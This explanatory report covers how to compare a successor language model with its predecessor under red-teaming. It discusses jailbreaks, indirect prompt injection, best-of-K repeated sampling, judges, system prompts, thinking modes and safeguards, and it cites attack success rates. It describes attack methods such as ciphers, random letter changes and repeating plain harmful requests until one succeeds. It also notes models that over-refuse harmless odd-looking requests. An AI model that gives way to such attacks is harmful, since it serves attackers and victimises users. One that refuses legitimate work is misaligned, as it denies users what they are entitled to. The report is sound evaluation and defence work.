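# Comparing a new AI model with its predecessor under red-teaming: test design, hardening and the meaning of "most robust"

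## What is compared when a new model is attacked alongside the old one

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking an AI model, or a product that contains one, to find out how it fails. People do this by hand or use software to do it in bulk. When a new language model (the successor) replaces an old one (the predecessor), the developer often red-teams both and reports which resists better. Security firms, research groups and public institutes run similar comparisons. The result is usually a pair of percentages. Besides the models themselves, these percentages depend on the attacks, each model's settings, any protection around it and the rule for counting an attack as successful.

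### Attacks, judges and the attack success rate

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) separates the hazard (the harmful outcome, such as a privacy violation) from the attack (the mechanism that brings it about, such as role-play or encoding). It tests each system on harmful requests stated plainly and on the same requests in disguise. Across eight models with freely downloadable parameters, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for disguised ones. A new model may refuse more plain requests than its predecessor and still show a larger increase in unsafe responses under attack.

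Prompt injection is a related attack that uses instructions from an untrusted source to override the ones a model should follow. In most products, the instructions it should follow include a system prompt, which the operator places before the user's conversation (to say that the model is a financial assistant, for example, and should be brief). The injection is indirect when a third party has hidden the untrusted instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. The US standards agency NIST (2025) attributes the weakness to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel, so that text meant as data can act as a command. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but often the victim in an indirect injection, so a rate measured for one should not be used for the other.

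A judge then decides whether each attack worked. The judge can be a person, a fixed rule such as a search for refusal phrases, or another language model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks, or of attack goals, that the judge counts as successes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name is misleading because published rates generally give the share of goals met, even though a tester may make many attempts at one goal.

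In a hypothetical test, a tester puts each of 40 harmful requests into five disguises and sends the resulting 200 attacks to both the old and new models.

| | Predecessor | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded, out of 200 | 36 (18%) | 18 (9%) |
| Requests answered at least once, out of 40 | 12 (30%) | 14 (35%) |

The successor has half the old model's failure rate when failures are counted by attack, but it is slightly weaker when they are counted by goal, because its failures are spread over more of the requests. Both rows are correct. The first measures how often an attack of this kind succeeds, and the second measures how many harmful requests an attacker with five tries could get answered.

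Chouldechova and colleagues call "18 is less than 36" a descriptive statement, true only of these runs. "The successor is safer" is an evaluative claim, which also covers attacks that nobody ran and assumes that the ASR is a sensible measure of safety. They liken a bad comparison of rates to a drug trial that compares three-year survival in one group with two-year survival in the other, a flaw that no sample size would fix.

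### The model and the system around it

The seller of a commercial chatbot usually adds a system prompt to the model, filters on its inputs and outputs, and monitoring for abuse across many conversations. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Security Leaderboard* that companies which host their own models can add defences beyond the model's safety training, and usually do. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, an attacker can manipulate how the model runs.

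An outsider who attacks a hosted model tests the whole system as it stands that week. If the successor does better, the cause may be better training or a new filter in front of a model that is no more robust than the old one, and the outsider often can't tell which. The difference may not matter to a customer of that exact product, but it matters a great deal to a firm that will run the model behind its own prompt and filters. Maple and colleagues predict, but have not yet shown, that systems with added protections will hold up better than bare models, and better still when the model inside is itself robust.

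Hardening is any measure that makes a model more resistant to attack. A protective system prompt tells the model how to treat suspicious input. Training on attacks changes the model itself, teaching it to refuse disguised requests. Filters leave the model unchanged and block dangerous input before it reaches the model or dangerous output before it reaches the user. None of the three gives complete protection. NIST warns that filters which are themselves language models can also be attacked, and may fail on the same inputs as the model they guard. Because a protective prompt can change the result so much, testers who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o ran both models with and without one.

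An easy but useless way to harden a model is to make it refuse everything. Maple and colleagues call a system that does nothing "vacuously safe". Three of the larger models in their benchmark gave fewer unsafe responses to disguised requests than to plain ones. One of several possible explanations is that these models refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, whatever the request inside. Such a model would also refuse harmless requests that happened to look odd, and an ASR computed only on harmful requests would not show this. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe (2026)* identifies the same gap in tests of encoded prompts. The usual tests of over-refusal (declining legitimate requests) use plain text, and the usual encoded attacks use harmful content, so harmless encoded prompts go untested.

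### Who makes the comparison, and what they must decide

A developer compares the two models before release to decide whether to deploy the successor and with what protections. Only the developer can test both models with the filters off, which shows whether an improvement came from the model itself or from the filters.

A firm that already uses the predecessor only has to decide whether to upgrade. Cisco (2026), which has an interest in the answer because it sells AI security products, suggests that organisations block a deployment when the new model does worse on the attack procedures and content types that matter most. It also asks for the attack success rate (ASR) by attack family (a group of attacks that work in a similar way) at every model release. The advice is still sound, because the average ASR can fall while the ASR for the one family that threatens a particular product rises.

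Outside testers decide what to test and how much to disclose, but they have no say over a model's release. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models (2026)*, an outside study from the AI Security Lab at the research institute AI4I, compares Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 under four families of automated jailbreak, using 7,826 harmful requests. Maple and colleagues withhold their attack prompts, partly to keep them from attackers and partly because developers could otherwise train against the test and raise their models' scores without making the models more robust in general.

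Regulators use comparisons to decide how much scrutiny a new model needs. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* belongs to a voluntary code by which providers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and it concerns only what the European Commission describes as the small number of providers of the most advanced models. Providers who sign must normally have independent outsiders evaluate a new model. They may skip this where the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks already count as acceptable, and that reference can be the provider's own earlier model. The conditions are strict:

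- The provider foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on benchmarks of general and of dangerous capability, apart from minor gains that add no material risk.
- The provider knows of no difference in behaviour or protection that would materially raise the risk.

A low ASR is therefore not enough to qualify for the exemption. A successor that resists attack better than its predecessor but is clearly more capable fails the second condition. Most flagship successors are more capable, so the exemption probably matters more for smaller releases. If the reference model later no longer qualifies, the provider has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped.

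### What a comparison with the predecessor can show

An attack success rate of 9% means little on its own, because a tester can raise or lower it by choosing stronger or weaker attacks. Running the predecessor through the same attacks gives a point of reference. The predecessor suits this role because it is the model the successor will replace, so the change between the two is what matters to existing customers. Experience with the older model in use also gives some idea of what its rate means in practice.

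This comparison measures only the change from the old model to the new one. In July 2026 the non-profit research group FAR.AI observed in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard (2026)* that developers had so far usually described their safeguards by comparing a model with the version before it. Such a comparison shows whether the model has improved, but "not whether it is actually secure against a common standard", nor how it ranks among competitors. In the invented example, a successor at 9% has half its predecessor's rate but may still be far worse than a rival's discontinued model at 2%.

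In FAR.AI's tests, Timm and colleagues looked for universal jailbreaks, single attacks that worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Among the attacks an experienced red-teamer assembled, 10 were universal for biology against Grok 4.3 and none were against its successor, Grok 4.5. A developer who reported only the biology results could have claimed that the problem was completely fixed, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 was vulnerable to about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. It also came last among the four current flagship models tested, with 63 universal jailbreaks among 1,000 randomly assembled attacks. The cost of breaking these four models differed more than a hundredfold.

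At the other end of the table, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol yielded no universal jailbreaks, but neither had their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the results don't show whether the newer models are more robust. The attacks were all static, meaning they were written in advance and never revised in response to a model's answers. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that revised attacks can do better against the strongest targets. A harder test might show that either generation is more robust than the other.

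### Why the newer model may be the weaker one

A new model may lack some of its predecessor's defences, because developers train it largely afresh and its abilities and safety training may not improve at the same rate. In 2023, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt called the resulting gap mismatched generalisation, in which a model can interpret a kind of input that its safety training never covered. They described a second weakness, competing objectives, in which an attack exploits the conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse.

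Disguised text is the clearest case of mismatch. A weak model that cannot read a cipher is protected from harmful requests written in one, but a stronger successor that can read it loses that protection. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities (2026)* covers 28 jailbreaks, many of them ciphers, and reports that under nearly all of them the more capable models lost less accuracy on ordinary benchmarks. These models were better at reading and answering the disguised questions, which also makes a successful attack more useful to the attacker. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions? (2025)* argues on similar grounds that any ability to decode hidden text creates safety problems.

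Tools give attackers another route, because a model that can browse, send email or run code takes in text from strangers and can act on it. An indirect injection that would once have only spoiled the model's writing can now cause a harmful action. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms (2025)*, models worked on travel plans, financial articles and program code while under attack, and the attacks succeeded more often against models whose work a judge rated higher. This correlation across models should be treated cautiously, and may arise partly because harmful tasks, like any others, take some skill to complete.

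Safety training has the opposite effect, which can be large. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks (2026)* reports an experiment in which a change of safety data cut the models' mean vulnerability, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.49 to 0.25. Two further sets of models, built on other training data, also improved, from 0.523 to 0.364 and from 0.521 to 0.382. The researchers had preregistered the opposite prediction. If people who control all of a model's training can be wrong about the direction of a change, a customer who knows only that a model is newer has little basis for predicting whether it is more robust.

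The two forces can make robustness rise and fall from one generation to the next. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, attacked four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models with a program that evolves a varied collection of jailbreaks against each target. The share of each final collection that drew a harmful answer was 21.3% for Gemma 1, 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4. Gemma 3 was the first to handle images, which may have disturbed its safety training, but Gemma 4 also handles images and had the lowest rate. Mitra leaves the cause open and, with three runs per model, claims no statistical significance. Still, Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in every run. It also did worst when Mitra sent the harmful requests without disguising them (11.3%, against about 5% for the others).

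The overall rates hide large changes in individual categories. The success rate of attacks on cybercrime requests fell from 83.3% for Gemma 3 to 1.9% for Gemma 4. Gemma 4 was the most robust of the family overall, but 52.8% of misinformation attacks succeeded against it, with wide variation between runs, compared with 7.4% against Gemma 1.

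## Setting the question: whose attacks, what counts as success, how many attempts

Gemma 4 resisted Mitra's attacks better than Gemma 1 overall, but far worse when the attacker wanted misinformation. These results are answers to different questions, so more testing would not show which one is right. Anyone comparing two models therefore has to choose a question before running any attacks. Otherwise, the default settings of their attack software determine what they measure.

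### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues, who presented their position paper at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, take their approach from the social sciences, where researchers have long measured things that nobody can observe directly, such as how democratic a country is. They start from a threat model, the computer-security term for a description of the attacker one is worried about. Theirs has three parts:

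- **Success criteria:** the rule for which responses to a harmful request count as a failure of the model.
- **Goal distribution:** the population of harmful requests that matter, including how common each kind is. A goal is one thing the attacker wants, such as a phishing page.
- **Conditions:** what the attacker knows, what they can change and how much they can spend.

Once a tester has fixed all three, there is a definite, though unknown, probability that an attacker under these conditions, with a goal drawn at random from the population, gets a response that meets the criteria. Chouldechova and colleagues call this the attack success probability. To estimate it, the tester uses a finite list of requests in place of the population and a judge in place of the criteria, then runs the attacks and counts the successes to get the ASR.

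Different testers can reasonably choose different populations of attacks. A bank might use the abusive requests in its own chat logs, and an institute that worries about biological weapons might use a list of requests written by experts. A successor could be safer than its predecessor on the bank's requests but more dangerous on the institute's.

The goal distribution also limits what one can conclude about a single model. Misinformation attacks succeeded against Gemma 4 far more often than cybercrime attacks did. This does not establish that the model is weaker against misinformation, because nobody has checked that the two sets of requests are equally hard to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing such rates to giving a novice test in one subject and a graduate test in another. They make an exception for requests sampled from what users really send, because the two success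 rates then describe what happens in use. Comparing Gemma 4 with Gemma 1 on misinformation alone avoids most of this problem.

### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements. Conceptual coherence means that a difference between the two underlying probabilities would support the claim the tester wants to make. Measurement validity means that each ASR actually estimates the probability it is meant to estimate. The mismatched drug trial fails on coherence, even if both of its survival figures are accurate.

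A definition of failure can be precise and easy to apply yet have nothing to do with safety. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a tester who counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as a failure.

The list of requests often undermines validity. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models with 160 questions they had written to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Even without a jailbreak, the models answered between 31% and 52% of the questions, and in some categories more than 80%. When Chouldechova and colleagues read the questions, they found that many were harmless. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering the ten questions about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably in seven and not at all in two. Several only asked whether the model could do something. On a list like this,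 a successor that has become better at answering harmless questions would look less safe. A judge that makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on the other's also undermines validity.

Running the same test on both models is not enough to make a comparison valid. If a developer's engineers have added the test questions to the successor's training data, the test no longer measures the same thing in both models. A valid comparison can also use different procedures. For example, a tester who measures toxic speech in Canada needs one definition for the whole country but different test material in English and French.

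In a 2024 workshop version, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, Chouldechova and colleagues took the stricter position that ASRs generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. That would rule out most comparisons between model generations. The later paper is more useful to a tester because it explains when a comparison can work.

### One response against the best of 392

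The main case study concerns Llama 2, a family of open-weight models that Meta released in 2023 and has long since replaced, but the mistake in method can occur with any model.

Huang and colleagues proposed an attack that leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model chooses its words. The most important of these is temperature, which determines how random the choice is. They compared their attack with GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an automated search for a string of characters to add to the request. On Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 89% for their attack and 31% for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

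Chouldechova and colleagues traced how each figure was produced. For each request, Huang and colleagues collected 392 responses, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge assessed only that one. The 89% is therefore roughly the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses succeeded. GCG refined its string over 500 steps and then got a single response to the final version, so the 31% is the share of requests for which that one response succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also have given GCG 392 attempts, using that many of the strings it produced along the way. The published figures are not enough to establish which attack is stronger.

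They then repeated the experiment with 49 responses per request under every setting. For the 13B model, a single response's chance of success stayed at about 20% under nearly all settings and changed only at the highest temperatures, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose steadily with temperature. Most of the attack's apparent power therefore came from the number of attempts. The result was less clear-cut for the smaller 7B model, whose single-response success rate rose noticeably with temperature.

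### Repeating the plain request

With enough attempts, an attacker may not need a jailbreak at all. The benchmark by Chu and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful on a goal if any of about 50 attempts succeeded, but the undisguised question was asked only once. Chouldechova and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B Chat each undisguised question 50 times, and 83% of them succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on that model, and most had scored below 60%.

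The 83% should be discounted somewhat. Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge from the original benchmark, and many of the 160 questions were the doubtful ones described above. They also set the temperature to 2.0, far above what most products use.

A later experiment meets two of these objections. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 requests from a standard list of harmful ones to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each, at the default temperature (0.8) of a common program for running open models. No request succeeded with a single response, but with 100 responses per request, a language-model judge found at least one success for 50% of the requests. An informal reading by hand put the figure at about 42%. Judges disagreed widely, and a simple search for refusal phrases gave 100%. Even by the lowest estimate, the model complied with about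 two in five requests when asked repeatedly, though it refused all of them when asked once.

Testers can easily make the same mistake when comparing generations. A tester might take the predecessor's ASR from an old report that allowed one attempt per goal, then test the successor with ten. The successor would look worse even if it were somewhat more robust.

### From one attempt to K attempts

The effect of repetition follows from a short calculation. Let p be the single-attempt rate for one goal, meaning the chance that one attempt at it succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent and p stays the same, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The within-K rate, the chance that at least one succeeds, is therefore

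1 − (1 − p)^K.

For a goal with a single-attempt rate of 1%, this gives about 60% within 90 attempts and 98% within 392.

Goals differ in difficulty, so the tester has to apply the formula to each goal separately and then average the results. For n goals with single-attempt rates p₁ to pₙ, the overall within-K rate is

(1/n) × the sum over all goals of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^K].

Nguyen and colleagues warn that averaging the single-attempt rates first and then applying the formula once generally gives a different answer. Two invented models show how much the answers can differ. Attacks on the predecessor always succeed for 4% of goals and never for the rest. Attacks on the successor succeed 2% of the time for every goal.

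| Attempts per goal | Predecessor: goals reached | Successor: goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | just under 4% |
| 3 | 4% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 4% | 18.3% |
| 100 | 4% | 86.7% |

At one attempt per goal, the successor is twice as robust as its predecessor, but by the third attempt it is less robust. At 100 attempts, an attacker can reach about 87% of goals against the successor but still only 4% against the predecessor, because attempts at the other 96% never succeed.

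A tester who averaged across goals first would put the predecessor's mean rate of 4% into the formula and get 98% at 100 attempts. The successor, at 87%, would then look more robust, although the predecessor's true rate is only 4%. The error arises because the formula rises steeply at first and then flattens, so under repeated attack a model that is slightly weak on many goals does much worse than one that always fails on a few. At 100 attempts, raising a goal's single-attempt rate from 0% to 2% adds 87 percentage points to its within-K rate, while raising it from 50% to 100% adds almost nothing.

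Which model is safer depends on the attacker. An ordinary user who asks once and gives up is less likely to get harmful help from the successor than from the predecessor. Someone with a script that repeats requests all night would much prefer to attack the successor. The predecessor's failures may also be easier to fix, since they are concentrated in a few goals that the developer can find and block.

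The invented figures are extreme, but a milder version of the same effect explains Huang and colleagues' result. As the temperature rose, the average single-attempt success rate on the 13B model barely changed. Some requests became less likely to succeed, while others rose from a success rate of practically zero to a slightly higher one, which was enough to raise the best-of-49 figure.

### How fast real rates grow

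Measured rankings also change with the number of attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. A model trained to write additions to the harmful request did better at one attempt, but random changes to the letters of the request had overtaken it by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of goals and the trained attacker on 75%. The same arithmetic applies to one attack on two models, because in both cases the growth in success with more attempts depends on how the single-attempt success rates are spread over the goals.

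For most real systems that spread is wide. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)? (2025)* examined leading AI systems on 159 harmful requests. For any one request, the chance that all K attempts would fail shrank exponentially with K, as the formula predicts. Averaged over all requests, it usually shrank more slowly, because the easy requests succeeded early and the hard ones remained. Feng and colleagues show that, when the success rates follow a beta distribution, the share of goals still unbroken after many attempts falls roughly in proportion to K^(−a), where a depends on how many goals have rates close to zero. If a is 0.3, ten times as many attempts would roughly halve the unbroken share.

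Testers who cannot run 1,000 attempts per goal might measure each goal's rate from 100 attempts and use the formula to predict the rest. This tends to underestimate the success rate. Take a set of goals that each have a true rate of 0.5%. About 61% of them will show no success in 100 attempts, and the formula then predicts that attacks on those goals will never succeed. The predicted rate of success within 1,000 attempts is about 39%, while the true rate is over 99%. Feng and colleagues found the same bias in practice. For the random letter changes against GPT-4.1-mini, predictions from 100 attempts gave a success rate of 77% at 1,000 attempts, but the measured rate was 93%. Their own method, which fits a beta distribution to all the goals together, predicted 89%. Over twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, it cut the average error from 12.0 percentage points to 1.7.

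Testers can calculate the chance of at least one success within K attempts without extrapolating, as long as K is no larger than the number of attempts already made. For example, if 2 of 100 attempts at a goal succeeded, 19% of all possible selections of ten attempts would include at least one success. Some developers already publish rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

These formulas assume independent attempts, so none of them covers an adaptive attack, in which the attacker revises each attempt in response to the model's last answer. The tester has to run such an attack to the full K attempts and count the goals it reaches.

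### What counts as an attempt

"One hundred attempts" can mean very different amounts of work, because an attack may ask a second model to rewrite the request dozens of times before sending anything to the model under test. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting calls to the model under test. Every attack has to make these calls, and anyone can count them, whereas outsiders cannot observe how much computation a commercial model uses. Real attackers are also likely to run short of calls, since providers limit usage and suspend suspicious accounts. The paper records calls to the attacker's own models separately, and no attack that relied on such a model made few calls of both kinds.

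They found a reversal like the one on GPT-4.1-mini when they counted calls. Against the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B, an attack that searches through a tree of rewrites succeeded more often than random changes at 5 calls (60.5% against 43.5%) but less often at 100 (91.5% against 96.0%). A rate at a single budget would have hidden this, so they plot success against the number of calls. An attack with only eight fixed templates runs out after eight calls, so its ASR at 100 calls is the same as its ASR at eight.

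Timm and colleagues instead measure cost in dollars. They assume an attacker on a budget who works through a pool of candidate jailbreaks one at a time, tries each on a few requests and tests the promising ones further. The cost of a reliable jailbreak is roughly the price of one attempt, times the number of candidates tried, times the attempts spent on each. Unlike the share of goals reached, this cost could rise simply because the successor's price per call is higher, even if the model is no harder to jailbreak.

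Testers also need a rule for combining several attacks. Suppose each of five disguises works on a different fifth of the goals. The best single disguise has an ASR of 20%, but an attacker who tries all five succeeds on every goal. Papers have used the label "Top-1" for both figures. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough (2026)* found gaps of 18 to 33 percentage points between them across two attack families and three models. The ASR of the best single disguise is the right measure if the worry is one jailbreak that spreads online, while the combined figure suits a determined attacker with a specific goal.

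### What to write down in advance

Some red-teaming can be done without settling these questions. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that testers often attack a model to find out what can go wrong, and that one example is enough to prove that a failure is possible. A developer who discovers that the successor leaks private data should fix the leak, whether or not the predecessor had it too. But counts of such discoveries can mislead when they are used as scores. If testers found 12 failures in the old model and 5 in the new one, the difference may only mean that they spent less time on the new one.

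For tests that do produce a comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define what they are measuring, preferably with a threat model, and choose probabilities whose comparison would support the intended claim. They also recommend checking that a model which complies with the listed requests meets the success criteria, and reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each attack, with a statistical correction if it differs much. NIST also complains that many AI evaluators do not say precisely what they measured.

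In practice, a tester should settle the following before the first attack:

- **The claim.** What should the result allow someone to say, and about which product and which attacker?
- **Success.** Is it enough that the model did not refuse, or must the answer be of real use? Does the ASR count responses or goals?
- **Goals.** Where do the requests come from, and do all requests count equally or all categories?
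- **The attacker.** What can the attacker see and change, and may they revise an attack after seeing the model's answers?
- **Attempts.** What counts as one, how many does each goal get, and does the attacker stop at the first success?
- **Combination.** Will the report give the best single attack, the combined reach of all attacks, or both?
- **Baseline.** How well does the plain request do with the same number of attempts?

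A bank that is replacing its chatbot might ask, "For what share of the abusive requests in last year's logs can a customer get usable help at least once in 20 attempts?" The bank can then test both models on that question, and readers can tell whether it is the question they care about.

The tester should also keep every prompt and response in order, with the judge's verdict on each. Anyone with this log can later recalculate the ASR for fewer attempts or with a different judge. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments on Llama 2 because the existing logs were not detailed enough for this.

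## Matching the conditions under which the two models are tested

A tester who has decided what question the comparison should answer can still spoil it by running the two models under different conditions. A matched comparison uses the same goals, attacks, attacker, budget, settings and judge for both models. Settings are easy to overlook because a tester who never changes them still uses the defaults, which may differ between model generations.

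Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports enough results to show the effect of mismatched test conditions. Anthropic attacked Opus 4.8 and its predecessor, Opus 4.7, with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade placed indirect prompt injections in 40 coding scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. Anthropic tested both models with and without thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. It also tested them with and without safeguards, which are mainly probes, small detectors that check the model's internal activity for signs of an injection.

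| Coding scenarios | Opus 4.7, attempts | Opus 4.8, attempts | Opus 4.7, scenarios | Opus 4.8, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking, no safeguards | 2.34% | 7.03% | 60.0% | 57.5% |
| No thinking, no safeguards | 10.43% | 17.44% | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| Thinking, safeguards | 0.43% | 2.09% | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| No thinking, safeguards | 1.76% | 4.11% | 52.5% | 65.0% |

The "attempts" columns give the share of all attempts that succeeded, and the "scenarios" columns give the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded. Anthropic labels the first measure "1 attempt", but a single attempt at each of 40 scenarios could only produce multiples of 2.5%.

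In every row, attempts succeed more often against the newer model. But if a tester left thinking on for Opus 4.8 and off for Opus 4.7, the rates would be 7.03% and 10.43%, and the newer model would look a third better. Applying safeguards only to Opus 4.8 would also reverse the result (2.09% against 2.34%). Readers couldn't detect either mistake from the two percentages alone.

Anthropic states in its summary that safeguards close the gap between the two models in practice. With thinking on, safeguards shrink the gap from 4.7 percentage points to 1.7, but the ratio between the rates grows from three to nearly five. The claim fits a mismatched comparison, Opus 4.8 with safeguards against Opus 4.7 without them, better than any row of the table.

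### Snapshot, reasoning, routing and temperature

A snapshot is a copy of the model saved at one point in its training. Developers test many of them, including some without safety training. Anthropic generally reports results for the final snapshot, but for many of its tests of dangerous capabilities on Opus 4.6 it used whichever snapshot scored highest. That is sensible when testing what a model might be able to do, but a robustness comparison should use the versions available to customers. A provider may also update a hosted model while outsiders are testing it. To detect this, testers can record the exact version and repeat a sample of the early attacks at the end. If the attack success rate has changed by more than chance would explain, the model or something around it has probably changed.

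Differences in thinking are harder to correct for because thinking can make attacks either more or less successful. It cut successful attempts against Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding, but raised them from 17.8% to 31.5% in Anthropic's browser test. On a benchmark of attacks on tool-using models, thinking also raised the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts against Opus 4.6 from 14.8% to 21.7%. Anthropic could not find out why because it had no access to the scenarios. A tester who discovers that the two models had different thinking settings therefore cannot correct the results afterwards and has to run the test again.

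Running both models at the same effort setting may not match how much they reason, because "high" may not produce the same amount of reasoning in one generation as in the next. Opus 4.6 has four effort levels, from low to max, and an adaptive mode in which the model sets how long it reasons. It helps to log how much each model reasoned and to repeat part of the test at a second effort level to see whether the ranking holds.

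With automatic routing, the product rather than the user picks the model that answers, and it may hand a conversation to a fallback model when a safeguard blocks the first. Anthropic explains that it ran one capability test of Claude Opus 5.5 without a fallback, so every safeguard intervention counted as a failure and the score was lower than it would be in practice. In red-teaming, leaving out the fallback would instead make the model look better, because a blocked attack ends there and counts in the model's favour. A fallback gives the attacker a second model to try, so a rate published for the successor may partly reflect another model. Testers should record which model produced each answer, if the provider discloses it, and count rerouted attacks separately.

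Temperature matters most when attacks are repeated. At temperature zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so 100 identical attempts reveal little more than one. If a tester runs the successor at zero and the predecessor at a normal setting, the successor's within-K rate will stay almost flat as K grows, which is a sign of the mismatch. Where a provider fixes the temperature of one model, the tester can only report the difference and avoid reading much into the repeated attempts.

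### The system prompt and the operational state

Most published jailbreak tests use no system prompt. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, measured how much this omission could matter. They define a model's operational state as the condition created by earlier context, which includes instructions from the operator or user and the conversation so far. The definition excludes temperature and technical choices such as compressing the model's parameters. Other researchers treat the attack success rate (ASR) as a function of the model and the attack, ASR(m, a), but Park, Kim and colleagues add the state, s, and write it as ASR(m, a, s).

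Their experiment varied only the system prompt. It covered seven small open-weight models from 2023 and 2024: Llama 2 in two sizes, Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Vicuna. For each model, they used three automated methods to turn 50 harmful requests into jailbreaks, with no system prompt in place. They then sent the same text to the model under five system prompts that were written to give it a personality, such as conscientious or agreeable, and not to affect safety.

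In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality raised the share of requests that succeeded. This count is weaker evidence than it seems, because each combination had five chances to show a rise and one extra successful request was enough. The large shifts are more persuasive. One attack's success rate on the smaller Llama 2 rose from 2% with no prompt to 58% under the conscientious personality, while another's on Llama 3.1 fell from 54% to 2% under the agreeable one. Fifteen ordinary job descriptions from a public collection, such as data analyst or writing coach, gave success rates between 10% and 86% on the smaller Llama 2, compared with the same 2% baseline.

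Without a jailbreak, no request succeeded in any state. A tester who tries plain harmful requests under two system prompts and finds no difference has therefore learned little about how well the prompts work under attack.

The size of the effect does not carry over well to other tests, though. When Park and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other lists of requests, with a simpler judge, the attack that had reached 58% scored zero in every state. Small changes of wording mattered too. For the larger Llama 2, the original agreeable prompt lowered the success rate from 14% to 6%, but ten paraphrases of it averaged 18.4%. All seven models are also old, and current flagships may not vary as widely. Testers should still use the system prompt that the product will have or, if it is not known, try several that differ in wording as well as in role.

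### Tools, products and filters

A developer may offer the same model through an API (a connection for other people's software) and in its own chat product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a test in which simulated users gradually pushed for help with election manipulation. Through the API with no system prompt, Opus 5 responded appropriately in 91% of conversations and Opus 4.8 in 90%. In the chat product, which has its own system prompt, Opus 5 did so in 91% and Opus 4.8 in 93%. The order changed, but the margins of error were three to five points, so neither model was clearly ahead in either setting. If the tester had used the API for one model and the chat product for the other, the result would have mixed the effect of changing the model with the effect of changing the prompt.

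When models use tools such as a web browser, a capable one may take a different path from a weaker one and never open the page that contains the injection. A model that gets lost would look robust for the same reason. In its browser test, Anthropic counts only injections that the model saw. Other testers can do the same, and can also check how often each model completes the task without an attack.

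That test used 129 web environments, with ten attempts in each. Against Opus 4.8 with thinking and no safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 62.8% of environments. Safeguards reduced these figures to 0.5% and 3.9%. VentureBeat, a technology news site, warns buyers that the low figures apply only to Anthropic's own products, because the API comes without the safeguards. The 31.5% figure is therefore the better starting point for a firm building its own browser agent.

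Two models tested with "filters on" may also have had different filters, so anyone comparing them needs to know which version each one had. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 in a browser, without thinking, behind the safeguards it had deployed with Opus 4.5 and then behind an updated set. Attacks succeeded in one of 389 scenarios (0.26%) with the old set and three (0.77%) with the new one. Anthropic preferred the new set because it raised one-fifteenth as many false alarms.

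When a test has few scenarios, safeguards can appear to make a model less robust. When Opus 4.8 controlled a computer through its screen, with thinking on, the share of scenarios broken within 200 attempts was 50.0% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. There were only 14 scenarios, and the whole increase came from one, where successful attacks went from none in 200 attempts to one in 200.

### The attacker and its budget

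The most quoted figures on Opus 4.6 show how a change of attacker can be mistaken for a change of environment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that Shade failed at every attempt in coding, with or without thinking and safeguards. In screen control, with thinking on and without safeguards, 17.8% of attempts succeeded, and 78.6% of scenarios had at least one success within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the figures were 9.7% and 57.1%. VentureBeat attributed the difference between coding and screen control to moving the "same attack" from one environment to the other.

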